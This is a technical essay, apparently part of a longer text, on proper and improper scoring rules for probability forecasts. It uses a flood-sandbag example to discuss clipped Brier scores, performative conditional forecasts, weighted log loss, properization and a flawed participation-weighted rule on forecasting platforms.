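The Brier, log and spherical scores are all symmetric about one half. Elliott and colleagues see no general reason for this, and illustrate their objection with a storm forecast for a coastal town. A fisherman who stays in port when no storm comes loses a day's catch, while one who sails into a storm may lose his boat, so his threshold for staying in port is low, say 0.25. A restaurant owner who sends staff home on a day that turns out fine loses more than one who is fully staffed in a storm, so her threshold for sending them home is high, say 0.75. A forecaster could weight the two groups by their numbers or revenue, but a symmetric rule weights them equally by default.

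Some common performance measures have much narrower weightings. Flores, Schiff and colleagues show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) that accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, puts all its weight on a threshold of 0.5 if the classifier also starts to act at 0.5. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Among papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers, more than half at two of the conferences used accuracy, and fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule.

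Another popular measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the event than to a random case without it. Hand pointed out in 2009, and Flores and colleagues repeat, that for a calibrated model this area reflects an average loss in which each threshold is weighted by how often the model predicts that probability. Comparing two models by this area can therefore weight the thresholds differently for each model, as if the models had different users.

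An evaluator who doesn't trust any weighting can instead look at the largest loss over all bounded payoffs, as Hu and Wu (2024) do in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*.

### The clipped Brier score

Doctors have complained that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that this makes it a poor guide to clinical usefulness. Many of these critics prefer decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit against the threshold t. Net benefit is the share of all patients who are ill and get treatment, minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are healthy and get treatment. The factor t/(1 − t) weighs needless treatments against needed ones, so at a threshold of 0.2, four needless treatments cancel one needed one.

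Flores and colleagues accept the complaint and change the range of the average. They keep equal weights, but only on thresholds between two limits a and b. The integrals then have a simple form. Move any prediction below a up to a and any prediction above b down to b, and write clip(p) for the result. With y = 1 for an event and y = 0 for none, the average loss over thresholds from a to b is

[(y − clip(p))² − (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a)).

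The second square is the part of the error caused by clipping, which even a perfect forecaster would incur. Flores and colleagues print the formula without the 2, although it follows from their proof. This omission doubles every score but does not change the rankings.

They also repeated the simulation behind the 2017 critique, in which a fifth of the patients are ill. Four of its eight rows show what is at issue (lower is better for the two Brier columns, higher for net benefit):

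| Test | Brier | Net benefit at 0.05 | Net benefit at 0.2 | Clipped Brier, 0.05–0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Under the ordinary Brier score, declaring everybody healthy does twice as well as using the highly sensitive test. The clipped score reverses this ranking and mostly matches the ranking by net benefit at a threshold of 0.05. The exception is treating everyone, which does well at 0.05 but badly at 0.2, because the clipped score covers both thresholds.

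The two sides disagree less than their dispute suggests. Net benefit at t equals the share of patients who are ill minus the average loss divided by 1 − t. Averaging net benefit over a range of t is therefore the same as averaging losses with weights of 1/(1 − t) instead of 1. Between 0.05 and 0.2 those weights only rise from 1.05 to 1.25, so the real disagreement was about which range to use. Flores and colleagues still prefer equal weights when patients differ in how much they mind treatment. Their scoring fixes the harm of a missed illness and lets the burden of treatment vary, whereas net benefit fixes the net gain from treating an ill patient.

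The range of thresholds can change which model a hospital should choose. For preventive breast cancer medication, the alternatives to the 1.66% threshold are 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on American screening data, one of which they had trained with an internal threshold of 2%. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score when only thresholds between 1.66% and 3% were counted, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. These results come from a single data set, but the ranking was stable when they moved the limits moderately.

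A clipped score is not strictly proper. With limits of 0.05 and 0.2, a forecaster who believes 0.3 gets the same score for announcing 0.9. If someone with a threshold of 0.5 later uses the forecast, the score has given the forecaster no reason to put it on the correct side of that threshold.

### Two strictly proper rules, two different actions

A forecaster who can report any number gives the same report under every strictly proper rule. The choice of rule starts to matter when something prevents that report.

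Suppose the flood service has two settings, and the forecaster may report only 0.1 or 0.6. Let q be the true probability. Under the Brier score the two reports have equal expected penalties when

0.81q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.16q + 0.36(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.35, the midpoint. Under the log score the condition is

q·ln 0.1 + (1 − q)·ln 0.9 = q·ln 0.6 + (1 − q)·ln 0.4,

so that q = ln 2.25/(ln 6 + ln 2.25), or about 0.31.

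Suppose the true probability is 0.33. The forecaster reports 0.1 under the Brier score, because its expected penalty is 0.274, against 0.294 for reporting 0.6. Under the log score the forecaster reports 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.782 against 0.830 for reporting 0.1. The householder therefore leaves the sandbags in the shed under the Brier score and puts them out under the log score. Her threshold is 0.2, so she should put them out. The report made under the Brier score raises her expected loss by 100 × (0.33 − 0.2) = 13, even though the rule is strictly proper and the forecaster has done nothing wrong.

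The mixture over thresholds explains where the switching points come from. Changing the report from 0.1 to 0.6 affects only users with thresholds between those numbers. It makes them act, and each gains q − t (a loss if t is above q). The forecaster should switch when the weighted gains outweigh the weighted losses, which happens when q exceeds the weighted average of the thresholds in between:

| Weight on threshold t | Switches to 0.6 at |
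|---|---|
| All on 0.2 (the householder's induced rule) | 0.20 |
| 1/t | 0.28 |
| 1/(t(1 − t)) (log) | 0.31 |
| 1 (Brier) | 0.35 |
| 1/(1 − t) | 0.38 |

A statistical model limits which probabilities a forecaster can give, though rarely to only two numbers. A model with the wrong form can't match the true probability in every case, and the rule used to fit it determines where it errs. Elliott and colleagues show that the choice of rule makes no difference in large samples if the model has the right form. When the form is wrong, different rules lead to different predictions and decisions in their simulations, except under symmetry conditions that real data are unlikely to meet.

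### Predictions that depend on the action

In the examples so far, the householder could check every prediction against the outcome, whatever she did, but with the blocked drain she can check only the prediction for the action she takes. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.9 if she leaves the drain blocked and 0.4 if she pays 20 to clear it. Leaving it has an expected utility of −90 and clearing it has −20 − 40 = −60, so she should clear it.

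There may be no single accurate forecast here. Suppose she clears the drain whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more. Any such forecast lowers the chance of a flood to 0.4, and any lower forecast leaves it at 0.9, so no single number would be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) discusses the same problem in forecasts of Covid cases that prompt social distancing. A conditional forecast solves it by giving one probability for each action. The pair (0.9 if left, 0.4 if cleared) is accurate whatever she does, provided that the forecast affects the flood only through her action.

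But only one of the two predictions can be checked against an outcome. Suppose an adviser supplies both, the householder takes the best action given them, and the adviser receives the Brier score for the prediction that applies. An honest prediction of p has an expected score of −p(1 − p).

| Adviser's pair (left, cleared) | Her best response | His expected score | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
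| 0.9, 0.4 (honest) | Clear | −0.24 | −60 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | Leave | −0.09 | −90 |

He does better by pretending that clearing the drain is useless. She then leaves it blocked, a flood is nearly certain, and his prediction of 0.9 looks excellent. She can't detect the lie, because his prediction for leaving the drain is correct and his false prediction for clearing it is never tested.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give a starker version in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to a bad outcome. In their form of the Brier score, where higher is better, the adviser expects a score of 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one. They credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with first noticing the problem, in markets where people bet on the outcome of each possible decision and the organisers cancel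 bets on the decisions not taken.

The Brier score fails here because it rewards predictability, regardless of what the householder wants. With the earlier drain figures of 0.4 and 0.1, the adviser would have correctly recommended clearing, but only because the better action was also the more predictable one.

One repair is to pay the adviser the utility she realises, or a fixed share of it, which Boeken and colleagues call a utility score. The adviser now expects −60 if she clears the drain and −90 if she leaves it, so he also prefers that she clear it. As with any induced rule, he has no reason to report his probabilities exactly, because the pair (0.9, 0.6) also leads her to clear the drain and earns him the same.

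Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled strictly proper rule to a utility score makes it strictly proper. If we add k times the Brier score, the adviser expects −60 − 0.24k from the honest pair and −90 − 0.09k from the false one, so he stays honest only if k is below 200. For any fixed k, he would still steer her towards the more predictable action in some decisions where the actions' expected utilities are closer. He can never reduce her expected utility by more than k/4, because two honest Brier scores differ by at most 0.25.

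Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the problem by letting the adviser buy shares in the result of the action he recommends. If we add 120 to all her payoffs, so that none is negative, and count them in tens of pounds, clearing the drain is worth 6 on average and leaving it is worth 3. Each share pays the adviser the full result, and the price starts at zero and rises steadily by 1 for each share bought. He stops buying when the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth. If he recommends clearing the drain, he buys 6 shares for 18 in total and expects 36 back, a profit of 18. If he recommends leaving it, he expects a profit of only 4.5. Stopping at 5 shares after recommending clearing would reduce his expected profit to 17.5, so he buys 6, and that number reveals the expected utility of clearing.

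Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule for this situation amounts to such a sale of shares. They also prove that the principal can give the adviser a strict incentive to recommend the best action and reveal its expected utility, but not to reveal anything else about what will follow from it. This is enough for the drain, because she can calculate the probability of 0.4 from an expected utility of −60. It is not enough if the flood could reach different depths. Suppose one action will certainly flood the cellar, at a loss of 50, while another is equally likely to lead to no damage or a loss of 100. If an honest adviser expected to earn more by describing the first, he would still recommend it when the second became slightly better. His expected payment must therefore be the same for both, and they show that he then loses nothing by describing one as the other.

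The result assumes that the principal always follows the recommendation. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) drop this assumption. Their principal chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each score by the probability of the action she took. If the householder leaves the drain one time in twenty, she multiplies the adviser's score by 20 when she leaves it. On average, each of his two predictions then counts as much as if it were certain to be tested. The honest pair has an expected Brier score of −0.24 − 0.09 = −0.33 and the false pair −0.58. She learns both probabilities, but she has to leave the drain blocked one time in twenty when she knows she should clear it, and so loses 1.50 a decision on average.

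If the principal consults several advisers and does not randomise in this way, the limits of the share scheme still apply. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that no adviser may hold a position that gains when the project fails, as a short-seller's does. The principal also cannot pay advisers by how far they change her mind, as prediction markets do. Unless she can judge beforehand how valuable each adviser's information is likely to be, a scheme that gives all of them strict incentives also pays those who turn out to have nothing useful to tell her.

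## Best responses to improper scoring rules

Under the linear score, a forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 0.4 maximizes their expected score by reporting 0. Anyone who knows the rule could have predicted this misreport. For most improper rules, we can work out which report each belief leads to, what happens to a user who treats the report as the forecaster's belief, and often how to undo the distortion.

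The report function maps a forecaster's true probability p to the report r with the highest expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, r = p. In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023) define the same map for any loss function (a score with the sign reversed, so lower is better) and call it the optimal post-processing. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) study predictors built to serve many losses at once, with a separate map for each loss.

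### Power losses

Code the outcome as 1 for a flood and 0 for none, and let the forecaster's loss be |outcome − r|^a for some positive number a. The loss is (1 − r)^a after a flood and r^a after a dry day, so the expected loss is

p(1 − r)^a + (1 − p)r^a.

With a = 2 this is the Brier penalty. With a = 1 the expected penalty simplifies to p + r(1 − 2p), a straight line in r. The line slopes upwards when p is below 1/2, so the best report is 0, and downwards when p is above 1/2, so the best report is 1. When p is exactly 1/2, all reports tie. The best reports are the same when a is below 1, except that only 0 and 1 tie for best when p is exactly 1/2.

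The case a = 1 is the linear score again, since the loss is 1 minus the probability given to what happened. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses it as an example of an improper rule in its *Scores FAQ*. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, give the same contrast between absolute loss, where the best response switches from 0 to 1 at a probability of 1/2, and squared loss, where the best response is the probability itself.

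When a is above 1, the best report lies where the derivative with respect to r is zero:

(1 − p)r^(a−1) = p(1 − r)^(a−1).

Rearranged, this gives the report function in terms of odds:

r/(1 − r) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(a−1)).

The forecaster reports odds equal to the true odds raised to the power 1/(a − 1). For p = 0.8, the true odds are 4. With a = 3, the reported odds are √4 = 2, which is a probability of 0.67. With a = 1.5, they are 4² = 16, which is a probability of 0.94.

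| True probability | a = 3 | a = 2 | a = 1.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |

Cubing the error penalizes large errors much more heavily than small ones, so the forecaster reports a probability closer to 1/2 than the one it believes. When the exponent a is between 1 and 2, the penalty for large errors is relatively light, and the forecaster lowers its expected penalty by reporting a probability further from 1/2 than the one it believes.

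*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) derives this formula for forecasts of a quantity, such as the height of a river. For each possible height, the forecaster gives a probability that the river will stay at or below it, and the loss is the sum of the power losses over all heights. When a is above 1, the best response distorts each probability by the formula above. When a is 1 or less, the best response is to forecast the median height with certainty. Other researchers had proposed the a = 1 version in 2005.

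The case a = 1 also shows that a convex curve isn't enough to make a rule proper. An honest forecaster's expected score under it is −2p(1 − p), which is twice the Brier curve and also convex. But the rule's scores don't come from the tangents to that curve, as a proper rule's would. The expected score for reporting 0 is the line −p, which is at −0.40 when p = 0.4, while the curve is at −0.48. Wherever a report's line is above the curve, that report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Brehmer and Gneiting credit Parry (2016) with noticing that the proper and the improper score share a curve.

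A forecaster who responds well to an improper rule can look incompetent. Under a = 3, floods follow on 80% of the days when the forecaster reports 0.67. A calibration test would find the forecaster underconfident, even though they know every probability exactly. Hullman and colleagues warn that an analyst who pays people by one rule and judges them by another will generally misread their answers. They make an exception for beliefs reported under a proper rule, which the analyst can safely score with a different proper rule.

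### Taking the report at face value

Suppose the householder doesn't know how the forecaster is paid. She puts out sandbags whenever the reported probability exceeds her threshold of 0.2, which is equivalent to odds of 1/4. By the report function, the reported odds exceed 1/4 when the true odds exceed (1/4)^(a−1). Converting these true odds to a probability gives her effective threshold, the true probability above which the distorted report leads her to put out sandbags.

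| Loss | Effective threshold | Largest regret | Average regret if all true probabilities are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 0.06 | 14 | 1.0 |
| a = 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 1.5 | 0.33 | 13 | 0.9 |
| a = 1 | 0.50 | 30 | 4.5 |

The cautious reports under a = 3 make her act too often. When the true probability is 0.1, she sees a report of 0.25 and puts out sandbags. The exaggerated reports under a = 1.5 leave her unprotected when the true probability is 0.3, because the forecaster reports it as 0.16.

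The umbrella carrier, whose threshold is 1/2, chooses correctly under all four losses, because none of them moves a report across 1/2. Someone with a threshold of 0.8 makes the opposite errors to the householder's. Under a = 3, this person doesn't act until the true probability reaches 0.94. An improper rule can therefore look harmless to anyone who tests it only on decisions where the two mistakes are equally bad.

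### Weighted log loss

Weighted log loss is probably the improper rule that people most often use on purpose. To train a model that predicts a yes-or-no event, engineers adjust it until its average loss on past cases is low. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, or if the event is rare in the data, they often multiply the loss by some w above 1 in the cases where the event happened. Including each of those cases w times in the data has the same effect.

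The expected score of a report r is now

wp·ln r + (1 − p)·ln(1 − r),

which is highest where wp/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), or

r/(1 − r) = w × p/(1 − p).

So the weight multiplies the reported odds by w. The Brier score with weight w also has this report function. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that multiplying a proper rule by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. At the extreme, an evaluator who scores only the forecasts made before actual floods gives no weight to dry days, so the best report is always 1.

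For the householder, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so an engineer building a model for her would choose w = 4. A true probability of 0.1 then becomes a report of 0.31, and 0.4 becomes 0.73. Her threshold of 0.2, which is odds of 1/4, becomes a report of 1/2, which is odds of 1. She therefore makes the right decisions if she acts whenever the report exceeds 1/2.

The householder may then apply her threshold of 0.2 to the model's report, because the report is a number between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability. A report of 0.2 has odds of 1/4, so the true odds are 1/16 and the true probability is about 0.06. She has counted the stakes twice, once in training and once in the decision, and acts as if a miss were 16 times as bad as a false alarm. At a true probability of 0.1, she puts out sandbags and loses 10 on average by doing so.

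Weighting rare events can lead to the same mistake. If engineers set w so that the cases with and without the event have equal total weight, then acting when the reported probability exceeds 1/2 means acting when the true probability exceeds the event's overall frequency. The Gerrity score implied the same threshold. If nobody meant to choose that threshold, it is right only by chance. If someone adds a second weight for the costs, the two weights multiply.

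### Weights during training or afterwards

Including the stakes in training may be a mistake even when nobody counts them twice. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares two procedures that would be equivalent if the models learned everything there is to learn. The first trains a model with weighted log loss. The second trains it with ordinary log loss, then multiplies the odds of its predictions by the weight.

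The main theorem covers any utility table with no negative entries in which, for every outcome, some action has positive utility. The engineer treats each past case as partly an example of "act" and partly of "do not act", in proportion to the utility each action would have had. If the underlying rule is strictly proper, the best report for each action is that action's share of the total expected utility.

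Adding 100 to all the householder's payoffs, for example, removes the negative ones. At a flood probability of 0.4, putting out sandbags is then worth 80 and doing nothing is worth 60, so the best report for "act" is 80/140 = 0.57. At 0.1 it is 80/170 = 0.47. The report passes 1/2 at a probability of 0.2, which is the correct threshold for acting. Adding 100 to the flood column and 20 to the other instead gives weighted log loss with w = 4, and the reports become 0.73 and 0.31. The decisions are the same but the reports differ, which is one more reason not to read them as probabilities.

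Autor and colleagues ran experiments on two standard tasks with several classes, diagnosing diseases from chest X-rays with a deep neural network and classifying images from the CIFAR collections with a transformer. In some variants, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. That class was either one of four diseases, ranging from pneumonia (0.3% of the training cases) to infiltration (10.5%), or one of two kinds of image that the models found hard. A further variant weighted every disease by the inverse of its frequency. They trained each model five times and scaled the weights so that a model reporting only the class frequencies would have the same expected loss with or without the weights.

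They then measured the weighted loss on test data, along with a classification utility that credits each correct answer by the weight of its class. These are averages over the five runs:

| Weighted class | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Utility: weights in training | Utility: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
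| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adding the weights after training gave a lower weighted loss in every row than training with them. Except for infiltration, the worst run with weights added afterwards beat the best run trained with them. The gains in utility were smaller, and two were zero, because a better probability improves a decision only if it crosses a threshold.

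This is surprising because the models trained with weights did worse on the measure their training was meant to minimise. Autor and colleagues' explanation is that weights give the right incentive for choosing a report but can weaken the incentive to learn the probability behind it.

Suppose a model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of patient, with illness probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and so treats every patient's probability as 0.3. With equal weights of 0.5, learning the difference would reduce its expected loss by 0.051. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the best reports for the two kinds are 0.92 and 0.99. Both are near 1, so learning the difference would reduce the loss by only 0.004.

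I trust the measurements more than this explanation. No model could do better on the weighted loss than one that minimised it perfectly, so the failure must come from imperfect training. The theory describes the incentives but not how training responds to them. Autor and colleagues also acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and with pneumonia in 0.3% of the cases, many of the relevant probabilities may be extreme.

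A rival explanation from statistics is that unweighted estimates are often less noisy. Autor and colleagues reply that unweighted training should then perform better even without later adjustment, and it doesn't. But unadjusted predictions are honest probabilities, which weighted log loss penalises, so they would score badly however well the model had learned.

Elkan had earlier conjectured that putting costs into training might make little difference compared with putting them into the decision, and a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that including them in the decision is what matters. Autor and colleagues regard their own results as consistent with this for events with two outcomes, and suspect that the harm from putting costs into training grows with the number of outcomes. So for a model that predicts only "flood" or "no flood", the stronger reason to leave costs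 out of training is that they are easy to count twice, once in training and again in the decision.

### Making an improper rule proper

One way to repair an improper rule is to take over the forecaster's calculation. The evaluator asks for a probability, applies the report function to it, and scores the result by the original rule:

S*(p, outcome) = S(r(p), outcome).

Brehmer and Gneiting call this properization, and prove that it produces a proper scoring rule from any scoring rule under which each belief has a best report. The construction is the same as for an induced scoring rule, with a report as the action, and the result is proper for the same reason.

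When a = 3, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.109 under the original rule if they report 0.8, and 0.089 if they report 0.67. Under the properized rule, the evaluator converts a report of 0.8 into 0.67 before scoring it, so the honest report now has an expected loss of 0.089. If the forecaster reports 0.67 instead, the evaluator converts it to 0.59, and the expected loss is 0.097.

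Properized weighted log loss is strictly proper too, and it keeps what was sensible about the weights. As a mixture over users, it gives a user with threshold t a weight of

w/(1 + (w − 1)t) × 1/(t(1 − t)).

This weight is the ordinary log score's weight multiplied by a factor that falls from w for thresholds near 0 to 1 for thresholds near 1. People for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm count for more, and the forecaster still reports a probability. Autor and colleagues in effect used this properized rule to score the models they trained without weights.

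A user who can't change the scoring rule can correct the distorted reports herself. If the forecaster is scored with a = 3, the householder squares the reported odds, which turns 0.67 back into 0.8. If a model was trained with weight w, she divides its odds by w. She can also leave the report unchanged and apply the report function to her threshold instead. She should then act on reports above 0.33 under a = 3, above 0.06 under a = 1.5, and above 0.5, the usual cutoff, under weighted log loss with w = 4.

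These corrections are reliable only if the person making them knows the scoring rule and the forecaster's reports are in fact a best response to it. If the forecaster was reporting honestly, the corrections introduce the kind of distortion they were meant to remove.

### When the report function has no inverse

When a = 1, every probability below 1/2 becomes a report of 0, so the householder cannot work out from that report whether the original probability was 0.01 or 0.45.

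Suppose for simplicity that all true probabilities are equally common. With honest forecasts, she would lose 18 a day on average. If she takes the reports of 0 and 1 at face value, she loses 22.5. If she understands the rule, she knows that the probability behind a report of 0 averages 0.25. That is above her threshold, so she should put out sandbags whatever the report, and she loses 20, the same as she would with no forecast. The rule has removed all the information useful to her, but none that an umbrella carrier with a threshold of 1/2 would need.

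Properization doesn't recover the information either. When a = 1, it produces the zero-one score, whose average over many cases is the misclassification rate. This score gives the forecaster no reason to distinguish 0.1 from 0.4, but Brehmer and Gneiting stress that it is still proper, contrary to claims on statistics blogs. When a is above 1, each probability leads to a different report, so the properized rule is strictly proper.

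Some rules have no best report. Suppose a forecaster of river heights states a mean and a variance, and the loss is the squared error divided by the stated variance. Stating a larger variance always reduces the expected loss. If the evaluator caps the variance, the best response is to report the true mean with the largest variance allowed, and properization gives an ordinary squared error for the mean. The problem doesn't arise for the yes-or-no rules above, where reports must lie between 0 and 1.

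### An improper rule on forecasting platforms

Some scoring rules are also improper by accident. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found one on Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other public forecasting sites that run on Cultivate Labs software. These sites averaged a forecaster's Brier penalty over the days with an active forecast, then multiplied the average by a participation rate, the share of the question's duration in which the forecaster had taken part.

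The flaw is that an early forecast matters much more if the answer turns out to be yes, because the question closes when the event happens. If the event happens ten days into a question planned for a hundred, someone who forecast on all ten days has a participation rate of 100%, not 10%, and those days count in full. If the event doesn't happen, the same ten days make up only a tenth of the final score.

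In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. Otherwise it can't happen at all, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards, with an expected penalty of

0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

The best report is 0.74. The scoring rule is a weighted Brier score with w = 52/2 = 26, so the best report multiplies the true odds by 26, from 1/9 to 26/9. A reader with the householder's threshold who took such reports at face value would act whenever the true probability was at least about 0.01.

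The exaggeration has no upper limit, because w grows as the early period shrinks relative to the whole. For a belief of 1% about something that could happen only on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen give the best report as 99.86%. That looks like a slip, since the calculation they use for the 10% case yields about 88%. The incentive is weaker in less extreme cases. For example, if an event has a 60% chance of happening by the midpoint of a question and no chance after that, the best early report is 75%.

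It is harder to say how much forecasters responded to the incentive, because Sempere and Lawsen show only one question where they seem to have done so. It asked whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, and the crowd's early probabilities were too high, as we would expect from the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did this deliberately, and suggest that forecasters may learn the habit by treating their scores as feedback. They also suspect that the rule made pushing a crowd's average forecast towards 0 or 1 look better than it was, though they guess that the effect was small.

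The company behind Good Judgment Open said it already knew of the problem. It had raised the issue during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but other participants voted against a correction. The company's in-house platform for its best forecasters used a proper scoring rule.

Weighting each day by its share of the planned period, regardless of when the question ends, fixes the problem. The total is then a fixed-weight sum of daily Brier scores, each of which is proper. But questions that end early count for less, which puzzles users. Metaculus already scored this way and had to add an explanation to its help pages.

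A December 2025 copy of Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* still describes multiplying the difference between the forecaster's Brier score and the crowd's by a participation rate, which is the percentage of "possible days" with an active forecast. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change the best report, since the forecaster can't control it. The incentive that Sempere and Lawsen described remains if the possible days end when the question resolves, but not if they run to the planned closing date.

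## Distorted payoffs and the decisions they change

An improper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report something other than the true probability. Even if the forecast is honest and accurate, its user can act on it wrongly by maximising the wrong payoffs. For example, the council may pay the householder for every night she has sandbags out, or she may dread a flooded kitchen so much that she counts the loss several times over. We call the utility she maximises her distorted utility, and the one by which we judge her actions her true utility.

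Suppose for now that every prediction is the true probability. The true table gives the losses F and M, the stakes D and the threshold t, as before. The distorted table gives F′, M′, D′ and t′. If F′ and M′ are both positive, the agent acts on predictions above t′, although she should act on those above t, so she chooses wrongly only on predictions between the two thresholds.

Medical statisticians usually give one threshold two jobs: deciding which patients to treat, and weighing needless treatments against needed ones. Rothblum and Yona separate these jobs, so that they can judge decisions at one threshold by the payoffs behind another. Their measure takes each prediction on which the agent acts, multiplies the gain from acting, D(p − t), by the share of cases with that prediction, and adds up the results. (They also divide by the smaller of F and M, which only changes the unit.)

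For example, suppose the forecast is 0.05 on 60% of evenings, 0.15 on 30% and 0.5 on 10%. With the correct threshold of 0.2, the householder uses sandbags only when the forecast is 0.5, and gains an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 per evening compared with never using them. With a threshold of 0.1, she also uses them when the forecast is 0.15, losing an average of 5 on each of those evenings, so her overall gain falls to 1.5 per evening. If she used them every evening, she would be 7.5 per evening worse off on average than if she never did.

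### Distortions of the flood table

The last two columns of this table use the true payoffs to show her maximum regret on any prediction and her average regret if all predictions from 0 to 1 are equally common.

| Distortion | She acts | Wrong predictions | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of 50 after any flood | Above 0.2 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 10 for acting | Above 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 10 | 0.50 |
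| Bonus of 30 for acting | Always | 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Misses count three times | Above 0.077 | 0.077 to 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.76 |
| False alarms count three times | Above 0.43 | 0.2 to 0.43 | 22.9 | 2.61 |
| Both errors count equally | Above 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 30 | 4.50 |
| All payoffs reversed | Below 0.2 | All | 80 | 34.00 |

The grant changes nothing because she gets it with or without sandbags.

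A bonus of b for acting lowers the threshold to (20 − b)/100, so with a bonus above 20 the householder acts even when a flood is impossible. She is right to count the bonus, since it is real money to her, but from the town's point of view it distorts her decision, because it only moves money from the council to her and the sandbags still cost 20.

A bonus's effect on the threshold depends on when the council pays it as well as on its size. If the council pays the 10 only when no flood comes, as compensation for a false alarm, then F′ = 10, M′ = 80 and the threshold falls to 0.11. If it pays only when a flood comes, as a reward for foresight, then F′ = 20, M′ = 90 and the threshold falls only to 0.18. The first payment lowers the threshold more because a flood is unlikely near the threshold, so she expects to collect that payment much more often.

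If she triple-counts the 80 she would lose by a miss, then M′ = 240 and t′ = 20/260, or about 0.077. The odds at her threshold fall from 1/4 to 1/12. (Tripling the whole flood damage of 100 would lower the threshold a little further, to 0.067, because she would still count the cost of the sandbags once.) Someone who believed the odds of a flood were three times what the forecast implied would act on the same predictions. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she has the payoffs or the probabilities wrong.

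People who choose a threshold to maximise accuracy count false positives and false negatives equally, perhaps without meaning to. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer may kill the patient and needless treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. They use the cost–loss model, with C for the harm of treatment and L for the harm of untreated illness. The two errors are equally bad only if C is half of L, so maximising accuracy amounts to judging erectile dysfunction half as bad as death.

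A programmer can reverse the payoffs by mistake. Suppose they enter the householder's costs as positive numbers and then tell the program to maximise. The threshold is still 0.2, but D′ is negative, so the program recommends sandbags below 0.2 and none above it, which is the wrong advice at every prediction. Swapping the two rows of the table has the same effect.

Swapping the columns is harder to notice. The program then recommends sandbags when the predicted probability is below 0.8, which is right between 0.2 and 0.8 and wrong everywhere else. A programmer who tested it only on forecasts in that middle range would find nothing wrong, even though the average regret is 16.

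### What a shifted threshold costs

A householder who puts out sandbags at a prediction of 0.1 because she counts misses three times has a regret of 10. If all predictions from 0 to 1 are equally common, we can find her average loss by adding up the regret between the two thresholds:

∫ₜ′ᵗ D(t − p) dp = (D/2)(t − t′)².

For her, the loss is 50 × 0.123², or about 0.76. The formula uses the true stakes, D, because we judge her by the true table. The shift is squared because a bigger shift affects more predictions and raises the average regret on each, so halving the shift cuts the loss to a quarter.

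Used correctly, the forecasts reduce her average daily loss from 20 to 18, so the extra 0.76 a day she loses by counting misses three times is over a third of their benefit. If she counted false alarms three times instead, the extra loss would be 2.61 a day, which is more than the forecasts save, and she would do better to ignore them. Both distortions change the odds at the threshold by a factor of three, but starting from a probability of 0.2, tripling the odds moves the threshold much further than dividing them by three.

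Real predictions are rarely spread evenly, and where they cluster can matter more than the size of the distortion. A bonus of 1 moves the threshold only to 0.19, and lowers the householder's average payoff by 0.005 if predictions are evenly spread. If the forecast is 0.191 every evening, she puts out sandbags every evening and her average payoff falls by 0.9, 180 times as much. If the forecast on another river is always either 0.02 or 0.7, she could give misses twelve times their true weight there without changing any decision.

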